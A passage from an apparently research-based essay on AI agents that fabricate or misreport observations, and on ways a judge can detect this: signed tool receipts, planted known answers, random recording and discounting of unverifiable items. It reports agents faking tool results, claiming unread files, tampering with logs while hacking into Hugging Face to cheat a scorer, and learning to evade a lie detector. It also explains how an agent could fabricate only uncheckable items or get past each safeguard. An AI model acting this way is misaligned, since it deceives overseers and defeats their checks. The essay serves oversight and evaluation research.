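Gurram's study also shows that judges can easily miss such inventions when they consider only whether an answer seems plausible. Three people graded 100 runs using a description of each task, without seeing the tools' true output. A program with access to that output could grade 85 of these runs, and it disagreed with the majority of the graders on 18. When Gurram examined the disagreements, the true output supported the program in 16 cases and the people in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had used no tool but described a believable result. A crude automatic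 score based on matching words rated 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers correct, while the program that checked them against the tools' output rated 5.6% correct.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent can also run a tool properly but present the result as the answer to a different question. In another of Gurram's experiments, the software changed one detail of the agent's first request before running it, such as replacing London with Manchester. The agent could notice only by reading the result carefully. When the altered request ran without errors, 71.0% of final answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. Agents rarely repeated the request with the correct city.

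Similar mix-ups occur in scientific papers written by AI agents. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark's public collection of 135 papers, in which nine agents reported their own experiments on fifteen open research problems. The benchmark's AI judge had passed only 21 of them for research integrity. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work, such as claiming ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The judge almost never found cruder kinds of cheating, such as results typed directly into the code.

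Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced individual numbers back to the agents' files. People examined 256 numbers from 18 papers and judged that 211 were reported results. They traced 158 of these to the right source. Another 47 matched a number in the files that belonged to something else, and the remaining six had no source there. Some papers gave a baseline method's score as the new method's, or a single run's result as an average of several. One reported that a method multiplied the cost by 1.57, when the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

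This suggests that agents invent fewer numbers than the integrity failures might imply, but 47 out of 53 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The files contained so many numbers that an invented one would probably have matched something and been counted among the 47. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the files. The example scores that belong to closely related experiments do look like mix-ups, but the 1.57 could be a mix-up or a coincidence.

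For the same reason, a re-check that only looks for the reported number somewhere in the agent's records is almost useless, and would have passed between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in this collection. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. It approved seven of the 53 unsupported numbers, while an AI model that saw the same evidence as the human labellers approved 19.

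The trade-off was that the stricter program approved only about half of the sound numbers. Most of the results it did not approve were traceable, so a judge that penalised every number without an obvious source would mostly punish accurate reporting. Even a number with no source in the files isn't proof of fabrication, since the agent may have calculated it correctly and not saved the result.

### What these studies could not count

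The four studies used different tasks and definitions, so their rates can't be combined into one figure for how often agents misreport. They also differ in whether a judge could detect false reports by comparing them with the agent's log.

| Study | False report | How often | Would the log expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Claiming or implying a complete review | 622 of 1,140 runs | Yes, given a list of the files |
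| Kaynar and colleagues | Confident wrong answer after a tool fault | 17.3% of 2,100 runs | Often, but not if the tool returned partial data |
| Gurram | Result stated without running any tool | 0–42.5% of runs, depending on the model | Yes |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Number without support in the right source | 53 of 211 sampled results | Only if the judge finds the right experiment |

Researchers can count a false report only if they know the truth, so the four studies in this table used files, databases and simulated tools whose contents the researchers knew. None included anything that could not be checked, such as an unrecorded phone call. An agent that reported honestly on files but invented phone calls would have scored perfectly in all four.

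The results show that many current agents make false statements that their own logs contradict. This doesn't fit selective fabrication, because an agent that chose where to lie would avoid claiming to have read a file when its log shows it didn't. But the agents in these studies were not told that anyone would read the logs. An agent that assumed its reader would see only the final report might make the same false claims. If it learned that the logs would be read, it might stop, or switch to false claims that the logs couldn't contradict.

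An incident in July 2026 suggests that some agents do consider what a checker will see. OpenAI agents were supposed to be working in isolation on a test of hacking skills, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat the test's automatic scorer. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that agents expecting the scorer to inspect their logs had tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. These agents expected a check and falsified the evidence, rather than limiting their false claims to things that could not be checked. Because this was not a controlled experiment, it is unknown what they would have done if they had not expected an inspection.

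### Telling the agent what the judge can check

A controlled experiment would vary what the agent knows about the checks and measure where its false reports appear. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closest so far, with a game between two language models. The sender learns the facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a message about them. The receiver tries to work out the facts and can pay to check some of the claims. Both models know which facts the receiver can check, and the sender loses points when a fully reliable check contradicts its message.

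Mahmud and colleagues separately measured false claims about checkable facts, false claims about uncheckable ones, and facts that the sender left out. Among the five models they tested, the mix of these strategies changed with how much the receiver could verify. Models that did well as senders often did badly as receivers, so a model that writes persuasive reports may not be equally good at judging them.

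This shows that language models can adapt what they say to what a reader can check. But the sender's instructions gave it a reason to mislead the receiver and explained exactly how checking worked. The game also gave the sender its facts, so it didn't have to find them. An agent investigating a payment server has no instruction to make the answer look favourable, and would have to work out what the judge can verify.

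Zhang and colleagues also varied the rules for checking, and the models' reports changed when the models could see the payoffs. Those reports described which parts of a question had influenced the model's answer, and every part could be tested. Okamoto and colleagues told purchasing agents that audits were unlikely, which made several of them break a rule more often, but the study didn't give the agents a mix of items that an auditor could and couldn't check.

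No published experiment appears to have had an agent make both checkable and uncheckable observations, varied what it was told about the checks, and counted the false reports of each kind. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by asking agents to read files and interview simulated staff, and secretly recording every interview. They would tell one group of agents that a judge might check anything, a second that a judge could check only the files, and a third nothing about checks. If the second group invented more interviews than the first while reporting the files at least as accurately, that would be good evidence of selective fabrication.

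Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 10% of agents in the first group invent an interview and 15% in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, researchers would need nearly 700 runs in each group. Three groups would take about 2,000 runs, roughly as many as Kaynar and colleagues used.

### Taxpayers and the lines nobody else reports

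People have long had to make reports that the recipient can check only in part. A tax authority can compare some lines of a tax return with records from employers and banks, but for other lines it has only the taxpayer's word unless it audits the return.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the other half alone. It found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that employers, banks or others had already reported to it. Overall evasion was still modest because others report most income in Denmark.

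The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters warning of a possible audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, where routine checks had been weak. Neither affected declarations of income that others reported, which were already close to accurate.

The comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence because people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. The effect of the letters doesn't have this problem, since the tax authority chose the recipients at random. The audits could measure evasion on self-reported income because it is hard, but not impossible, to check. The results leave out any income the auditors couldn't find, just as the studies of AI agents leave out unrecorded phone calls.

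The Danish results are therefore better evidence about weakly checked items than about uncheckable ones. They apply best to an agent that knows which of its observations the judge already has on record. Danish taxpayers know which figures the tax authority has because it sends them a return with those figures already filled in. A judge could give an agent the same knowledge by showing it the judge's log before asking for a report. The agent would then probably report the logged items very accurately, but that would be little evidence that it reported its phone calls accurately.

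### Ecuadorian firms that corrected one line and changed another

The Danish study shows where false reports were most common, but not that anyone shifted their false reporting elsewhere in response to a check. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017), a study of firms in Ecuador, comes closer to showing such a shift. The tax authority compared the revenue on firms' tax returns with information from other sources and notified firms whose figures didn't agree. Those firms could then file a corrected return.

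These firms declared more revenue, matching the authority's estimate if the notice gave one. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so a firm that declared another $100,000 of revenue reported only about $4,000 more in taxable profit. The authority had good information on revenue but much less on costs, so it corrected the revenue figure but collected little extra tax.

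Some of the extra costs may have been real. A firm that hides a sale may also hide the purchase of the goods it sold, and once it declares the sale, it has reason to declare the purchase too. That would make the firms less dishonest in their second return. Even so, a judge that corrects the items it can check may not reach a more accurate conclusion if the reporter can still adjust the others.

The payment-server judge would be in a similar position if it told the agent that item 14 had failed and invited a corrected report. The agent could then report the fallback line accurately and invent a phone call that explains it away. The recommendation would stay the same, and the new report would pass the check that the old one failed. A judge that allows corrections should therefore look closely at any uncheckable items that first appear in the second report.

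Whether an AI agent would fabricate only what cannot be checked depends partly on what it stands to gain. A firm keeps the tax it avoids, and its accountant knows which lines of the tax return the authority can verify. The false reports in the studies of AI agents look more like habits of filling gaps and claiming that work is finished than plans to protect a gain. But partial checking during training could produce selective fabrication without any plan, as it did in the models that learned which of their lies a detector missed.

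### Liars and checkable details

Psychologists have found a related pattern in what liars mention. *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) describes an experiment in which 38 people wrote either a true or a false account of how they had spent a recent half-hour. Liars gave fewer details that an investigator could check, such as a phone call or something done with a named person, than truth-tellers did. Both groups gave about the same number of details that nobody could check.

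Nahari and colleagues explain this as a compromise. Liars want to give plenty of detail because a vague story sounds false, but they also want to avoid details that could expose them, so they give details that cannot be checked. Similarly, people in the card game described earlier seldom let the other player see a card they had lied about.

In another study the same year, the three researchers told some participants that the interviewer would look for details that could be checked. Truth-tellers then supplied more of these details but liars didn't, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. The experiments with AI agents don't vary the instructions in this way.

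Later work confirmed the pattern but suggests that it is too weak to show whether a particular statement is true. Two 2021 meta-analyses, by Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer and by Palena, Caso and colleagues, found that truth-tellers give more checkable details on average. Verschuere and colleagues put the difference at a little under half a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen true statement would contain more checkable details than a randomly chosen false one only slightly more than six times out of ten. Most of the liars in this research lied because an experimenter asked them to, and people who lie for their own reasons may behave differently.

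The finding that liars give fewer checkable details probably carries over to AI agents less well than the other human findings. A person who invents a whole afternoon has no true checkable details to give, but an agent that really made 195 of its 200 observations has plenty. An honest agent might have few because its task consisted mostly of phone calls. The share of checkable details in a report therefore depends more on the job than on the agent's honesty.

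The agents studied so far also don't seem to be as cautious as human liars. The people in these experiments avoided details that an investigator could check, but many of the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested claimed to have read files that their own logs showed they had never opened.

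## Making unverifiable observations harder to fake

Most of the 80 uncheckable items in the payment-server report are uncheckable because nobody kept a copy of what the agent saw or heard. Before the next investigation, the company can set up its tools to keep one. It can also plant observations whose true values it knows, or keep the agent uncertain about what the company can check. After receiving the report, it can count sampled items it can't check as failures, or make its decision without relying on them.

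### Recording at the source

A language model doesn't usually run tools itself. It writes a request, and software called the *runtime* carries it out and returns the output. The runtime can therefore keep its own copy of what the agent observed. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* proposes that the runtime create a signed receipt for every tool call. The receipt includes the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, and facts such as the number of results. The model never sees the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen.

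Nobody can repeat a reading of live traffic from last Tuesday, but if the monitoring tool stored and signed its output, the judge can compare item 131 with that record. Stored records also let the judge check a report about a web page that has since changed, or about a phone call on a recorded line.

Recording receipts adds little overhead. Comparing a reply with its receipts took under 15 milliseconds, whereas a cryptographic proof that a model ran correctly takes minutes and doesn't show that the model's answer is true. In 1,800 test scenarios, the receipt system caught 91% of the false replies and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The errors were artificial, so real ones may be harder to catch.

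The difficult step is comparing the agent's sentences with the records. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the recorder in a separate process, where code running alongside the agent can't reach the signing key. In a test of 40 tool calls, 30 of which failed in various ways, every record was correct. In 60 live runs, a small language model then picked out replies claiming that the agent had completed an action, and fixed rules compared those claims with the records. This check caught 25 of the 26 replies that claimed something the records didn't support, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies.

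An agent could also attach a genuine but irrelevant record to a claim, such as last month's reading of a different server. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) guards against this by using one hash to tie a claim's exact wording to the source passage, the version of the source and the steps that led to the claim. The check detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap these parts. When the citation and the log were separate, a check caught only 18% of claims moved from one answer to another. But a correctly attached record may still not support the claim. A simple test for words shared by the claim and its source accepted all 16 claims that Hu and colleagues wrote to fool it.

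### A tool layer for genome writing

*PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) extends recording at the source with a set of tools for planning how to insert a gene into the human genome. This planning requires numbers that a language model can't know without a calculation, such as how many unintended sites an enzyme is likely to affect. Each tool returns its result in a fixed format that includes where the number came from. If a tool can't calculate a number, it returns "unknown".

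Ali and colleagues gave three models 40 planning goals that each required six such numbers, 240 in all. The table shows how many of them the models invented.

| Model | Invented without tools | Invented without tools, after a warning not to | Invented with tools | Numbers or explicit "unknowns" obtained from tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
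| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27% |

The zeros in the column for models with tools follow largely from the study's design. Ali and colleagues counted a number as invented if no tool call had produced it, and their format keeps such numbers out of tool results. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) makes the same point about a filter that removes unsigned records before a model can read them. The model never acts on those records, which shows only that the filter works.

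An agent could still write an invented number in its own text. None did so in 40 goals, but by the formula for clean samples, the true rate could be as high as about 7% of goals. A tool layer can also make an agent honest without making it useful. The smallest model invented nothing but obtained only about a quarter of what it needed.

The format guarantees where a number came from, but not that it is right. For example, one tool predicts how strongly an inserted gene will be expressed. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with measurements when it used detailed data, but only about 0.16 when it used the coarser data that the system supplies by default. Ali and colleagues label the predictions from the coarser data as unvalidated. In the payment case, a signed result could likewise be wrong if it came from a stale backup.

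The results aren't signed yet, although Ali and colleagues suggest adding signatures. The program stops an agent from altering a result by ordinary means, but only until the result leaves the program as plain text. An agent that can run its own code in the same program can also bypass this protection.

### What the recorder misses

A recorder covers only the channels that pass through it. Maxwell's system depends on the agent having no other way to act, such as direct access to a command line. The receipt system doesn't record the steps inside another company's research agent, so it has to fetch the cited pages again, and it caught only 78% of invented sources. If the payment company recorded 75 of its 80 uncheckable items, an agent that knew which five remained could fabricate those.

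AI companies' signatures don't fill this gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of the four companies it compared, Anthropic and Google, sign parts of a model's reasoning or its tool requests. These signatures let the company check that nobody has altered what the model wrote, but an outside judge can't use them as proof. A signature on a request also doesn't show what the tool returned.

An agent can influence what goes into the record without tampering with the recorder. On a recorded call, it could ask "You don't use the old server any more, do you?" and get the answer it wants from someone in a hurry. It could watch the traffic only at quiet times, or phone only the departments that moved first. The records would all be genuine, so the judge would have to consider what the agent chose not to look at.

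The agent could also pass an invented value through a real tool. If it runs a command that prints "0 connections", the runtime will correctly sign that output. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their method for auditing test results has this problem. The method traces each answer to the output of the commands an agent ran, and an invented value passed through a program looks as though the program calculated it. The judge therefore has to read the command as well as the output.

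*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which each agent's record also depends on a signature from the agent before it. If two neighbours in the chain collude, they can present a consistent false account. The signing software should therefore be outside the control of every agent whose work it records.

### Planting known answers

The judge can also check observations that nobody recorded if it arranged in advance what the agent would see. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) uses this idea to catch people who claim payment for calculations they skipped. Suppose a supervisor pays thousands of strangers to each search a range of inputs for one that a function turns into a target value. Almost all of them will correctly report that they found nothing, so anyone can skip the search and report the same thing.

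The supervisor therefore secretly picks a few inputs from each participant's range, calculates their outputs and adds these to the list of targets. A participant who searches the whole range will find all of these planted values, called *ringers*. If there are ten ringers, searching only 80% of the range gives an 11% chance of finding them all. The supervisor should also hide the number of ringers, because a participant who knew it could stop after finding the last one.

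The payment-server agent also reports many searches that found nothing. The company could send a few test connections to the old server during an hour when the agent is supposed to be watching, or ask some employees to mention a particular detail if the agent phones them. Suppose ten of the 80 uncheckable items concern these planted events. If the agent invents one of the 80 at random, it has a 12.5% chance of picking a planted one, so a penalty of seven times the gain is enough to deter it. If it invents five, the chance rises to 50%, and the penalty only has to match the gain. The judge can compare the report with its own notes, without re-checking anything.

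This works only if the agent can't guess the planted answer. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* points out that some tasks produce certain outputs more often than others, which a selfish contractor may exploit. Planting a quiet hour would be useless, because an agent that never looked would probably report a quiet hour anyway. Three connections at 2:14 would be much harder to guess.

But the more unusual a planted item is, the easier it is to recognise. The connections might come from a machine with "test" in its name, or four employees might use the same odd phrase. If the agent recognises eight of the ten plants, it can report those accurately and lie about one of the other 72 items. Its chance of being caught falls to 2 in 72, and the penalty needed to deter the lie rises from seven to 35 times the gain.

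Planted details are also better at catching an agent that skips the work than one that does the work and changes the answers it doesn't like. An agent that phones everyone will correctly report a harmless planted detail, then alter the one answer that threatens its recommendation. To catch it, the company would have to plant an inconvenient answer, for example by having someone in accounts say she still uses the old server. But an honest agent would then recommend keeping the server because of a dependency that doesn't exist. The judge would have to remove the planted answer and rework the recommendation, accounting for any further enquiries that the false answer prompted or cut short.

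### Keeping the agent guessing

The company may be able to check more than the agent thinks. It could keep its traffic logs for longer than its published policy states, or phone the woman in accounts a month later. If the agent can't rule out such checks, inventing an observation is riskier, and a smaller penalty may deter it.

Late checks will raise more false alarms about honest agents, because by then the woman may have forgotten what she said and records may have changed. A late check also works only if the agent still has something to lose when the result arrives. The company could hold back part of a contractor's fee until after the end of the quarter, but a developer may have finished training a model by then.

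Bluffing also stops working as the agent gains experience. Suppose the company never checks phone calls, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. The agent also believes that if the company does check, it has a 10% chance of catching each invented call. Each invented call that goes unpunished makes the agent more confident that nobody is checking.

| Invented calls so far, none caught | Agent's belief that the company checks calls | Risk it expects next time | Penalty needed ÷ gain |
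|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 19 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 38 |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 91 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | about 1,950 |

An agent that keeps no memory between jobs won't learn this way while working for the company. But training can involve many thousands of runs, and the agent could fabricate 50 observations very early on. Cundy and Gleave trained models with a lie detector, and the models learned to tell lies that the detector missed, even though nobody had described its weaknesses to them.

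The company can avoid this problem by actually checking some calls, chosen at random. Suppose it records each call with probability 0.1 and compares every recording with the report. If the agent reports a call on a line it never used, the company can detect that from the phone system's list of calls. The company can publish this policy, because the agent can't use past calls to predict whether the next one will be recorded. The agent always faces at least a 10% risk of being caught, so a penalty of nine times the gain is enough to deter a single fabrication, however much experience the agent has.

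The agent must not be able to tell which calls the company is recording. That may be hard where the law requires the company to tell everyone on the line when it is recording. The company could announce that it may record any call, and have the phone system select calls to record without any signal.

### When a sampled item can't be checked

A stricter judge could draw its sample from the whole report and fail any item it can't check, as Karamuk and colleagues do when the owner of private data doesn't open a selected item. Without that rule, the owner could withhold whatever looked bad. The rule is reasonable there because the owner committed to the items and should still have them.

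An honest agent can't provide a recording of a phone call that nobody recorded. If a report failed whenever the judge sampled an uncheckable item, a sample of 20 would fail almost every honest report with 80 such items out of 200. Even with only five uncheckable items, 41% of honest reports would fail, the same rate at which the judge would catch an agent that had fabricated five.

The rule gives the agent a reason to leave evidence, for example by emailing staff instead of phoning them. But it also gives the agent a reason to omit anything it learned by phone, including a warning that someone still uses the server.

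Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors testing whether a company followed its own controls ordinarily apply the strict rule and count an item they can't examine as a breach. When they test an account balance, they can leave missing items unexamined if their conclusion would be the same even if those items were wrong. Otherwise, they should consider looking for other evidence. They also consider why the original evidence is missing, since that may affect how far they can trust the company's managers.

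A judge can mark an item as unconfirmed instead of failing it. Sediqin and colleagues do something similar when they re-run a test's scoring program to check whether an agent deserved its pass. If the program won't run on the saved files, they don't treat the agent's claim as false, but they don't list the pass as trusted either. On one set of professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four of their conditions for trust. The payment-server judge could likewise decline to rely on a phone call it can't check, without penalising the agent for it.

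The "unconfirmed" label is useful only if it affects the decision. The genome-writing system screens designs for biological hazards and marks a design "unassessed" if the user hasn't declared anything it can screen, so that a missing check isn't mistaken for a clean result. But the system still issues a laboratory protocol for an unassessed design, with the label attached. Ali and colleagues found that blocking these designs would have stopped four existing workflows, and left open whether to do it. A busy manager could similarly approve the switch-off with 80 items marked "unconfirmed".

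Before drawing its sample, the judge can also ask the agent to say which items are uncheckable. It then samples from the other items and fails any that it can't check. An honest agent can declare its 80 calls, readings and vanished web pages without penalty. A dishonest agent could try to protect a lie about item 14 by declaring the configuration file uncheckable, but the judge can look for the file. The judge should try to check a few declared items in every report.

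The agent could still be penalised for honest mistakes. If it lists two items as checkable but their logs have since expired, a random sample of 20 from 120 will include at least one of them 31% of the time. The judge should look for other evidence before penalising the agent, as auditors do.

A declaration helps more if the agent makes it before it investigates. If the agent plans to phone accounts, the judge can ask it to write instead or use a recorded line. The judge also learns what the agent believes the judge can't check, without revealing whether the agent is right.

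### Deciding without the uncheckable items

The most cautious response is to accept a recommendation only if it would still hold even if every uncheckable item were as unfavourable as possible. If the agent recommends switching the server off, the judge assumes that the woman in accounts said refunds still used it, that there was traffic on Tuesday morning, and so on for all 80 items. If the judge would still switch the server off, the agent had nothing to gain by inventing any of them, so this rule deters selective fabrication without a penalty.

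The effect depends on what the agent recommends. If it recommends keeping the server because the checkout service's configuration file lists it as a fallback, the judge can open the file to check, and the 80 uncheckable items don't matter.

Discounting can also be harmless when a conclusion needs only a majority. Suppose the company just wants to know whether most of its 200 programs have moved to the new server. The agent reports, with one item per program, that all 200 have moved, and the judge re-checks 20 of the 120 checkable items and finds them true. At 95% confidence, at most 15 of the 120 are false, so at least 105 programs have moved even if all 80 uncheckable items are false.

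The recommendation to switch the server off fails this test, because one overlooked program is enough to make payments fail. If the judge assumed the worst about 80 items, it would keep the server no matter how carefully an honest agent had investigated.

Suppose the company has 100 old servers, and honest agents correctly report that 70 of them are unused. Stored records are enough to show this for 45, but the other 25 also require evidence from phone calls. By discounting the reports of those calls, the company keeps 25 servers it doesn't need. If each costs $6,000 a year, the company wastes $150,000 a year.

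Discounting observations that can't be checked may still be worthwhile, especially when a mistake would cost far more than caution. Suppose switching off a server saves $6,000 but costs $300,000 if the server is in use. The saving justifies the risk only if the chance of a mistake is below 2%. The judge can't learn from re-checking files whether that chance is 1% or 20%, because an agent that fabricates only what can't be checked would have files that look equally good in both cases.

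The judge can reduce the waste by assuming the worst value that fits the records it has checked, instead of the worst value imaginable. If every payment leaves a row in the old server's database and Tuesday morning has no rows, that morning's unrecorded traffic can't have included a payment. It might still have come from a monitoring program, whose loss would matter less. The phone calls about private spreadsheets would remain a problem, because no stored record limits what the staff might have said.

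Discounting can also discourage useful work. If phone calls never count, the agent has no reason to make them, and the company might never hear about a spreadsheet that still uses the server. The judge could discount only the uncheckable items that support the agent's recommendation and keep those that count against it, since an agent that recommends switching off the server is unlikely to invent an employee who still needs it.

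This assumes the judge knows which result the agent wants. If the company keeps a server whenever it is unsure, an agent that favours keeping the server doesn't have to prove anything. It can invent a worried employee or investigate badly. A contractor that is also paid to host the old server would have a reason to do either.

The company could also limit the damage in the worst case by disconnecting the old server for a day, with an engineer ready to reconnect it. If a forgotten program still uses the server, some payments might fail for a few minutes instead of a whole weekend. This tests the recommendation directly, whether or not the 80 observations are true, but a day without failures doesn't rule out a job that runs only at the end of the quarter.
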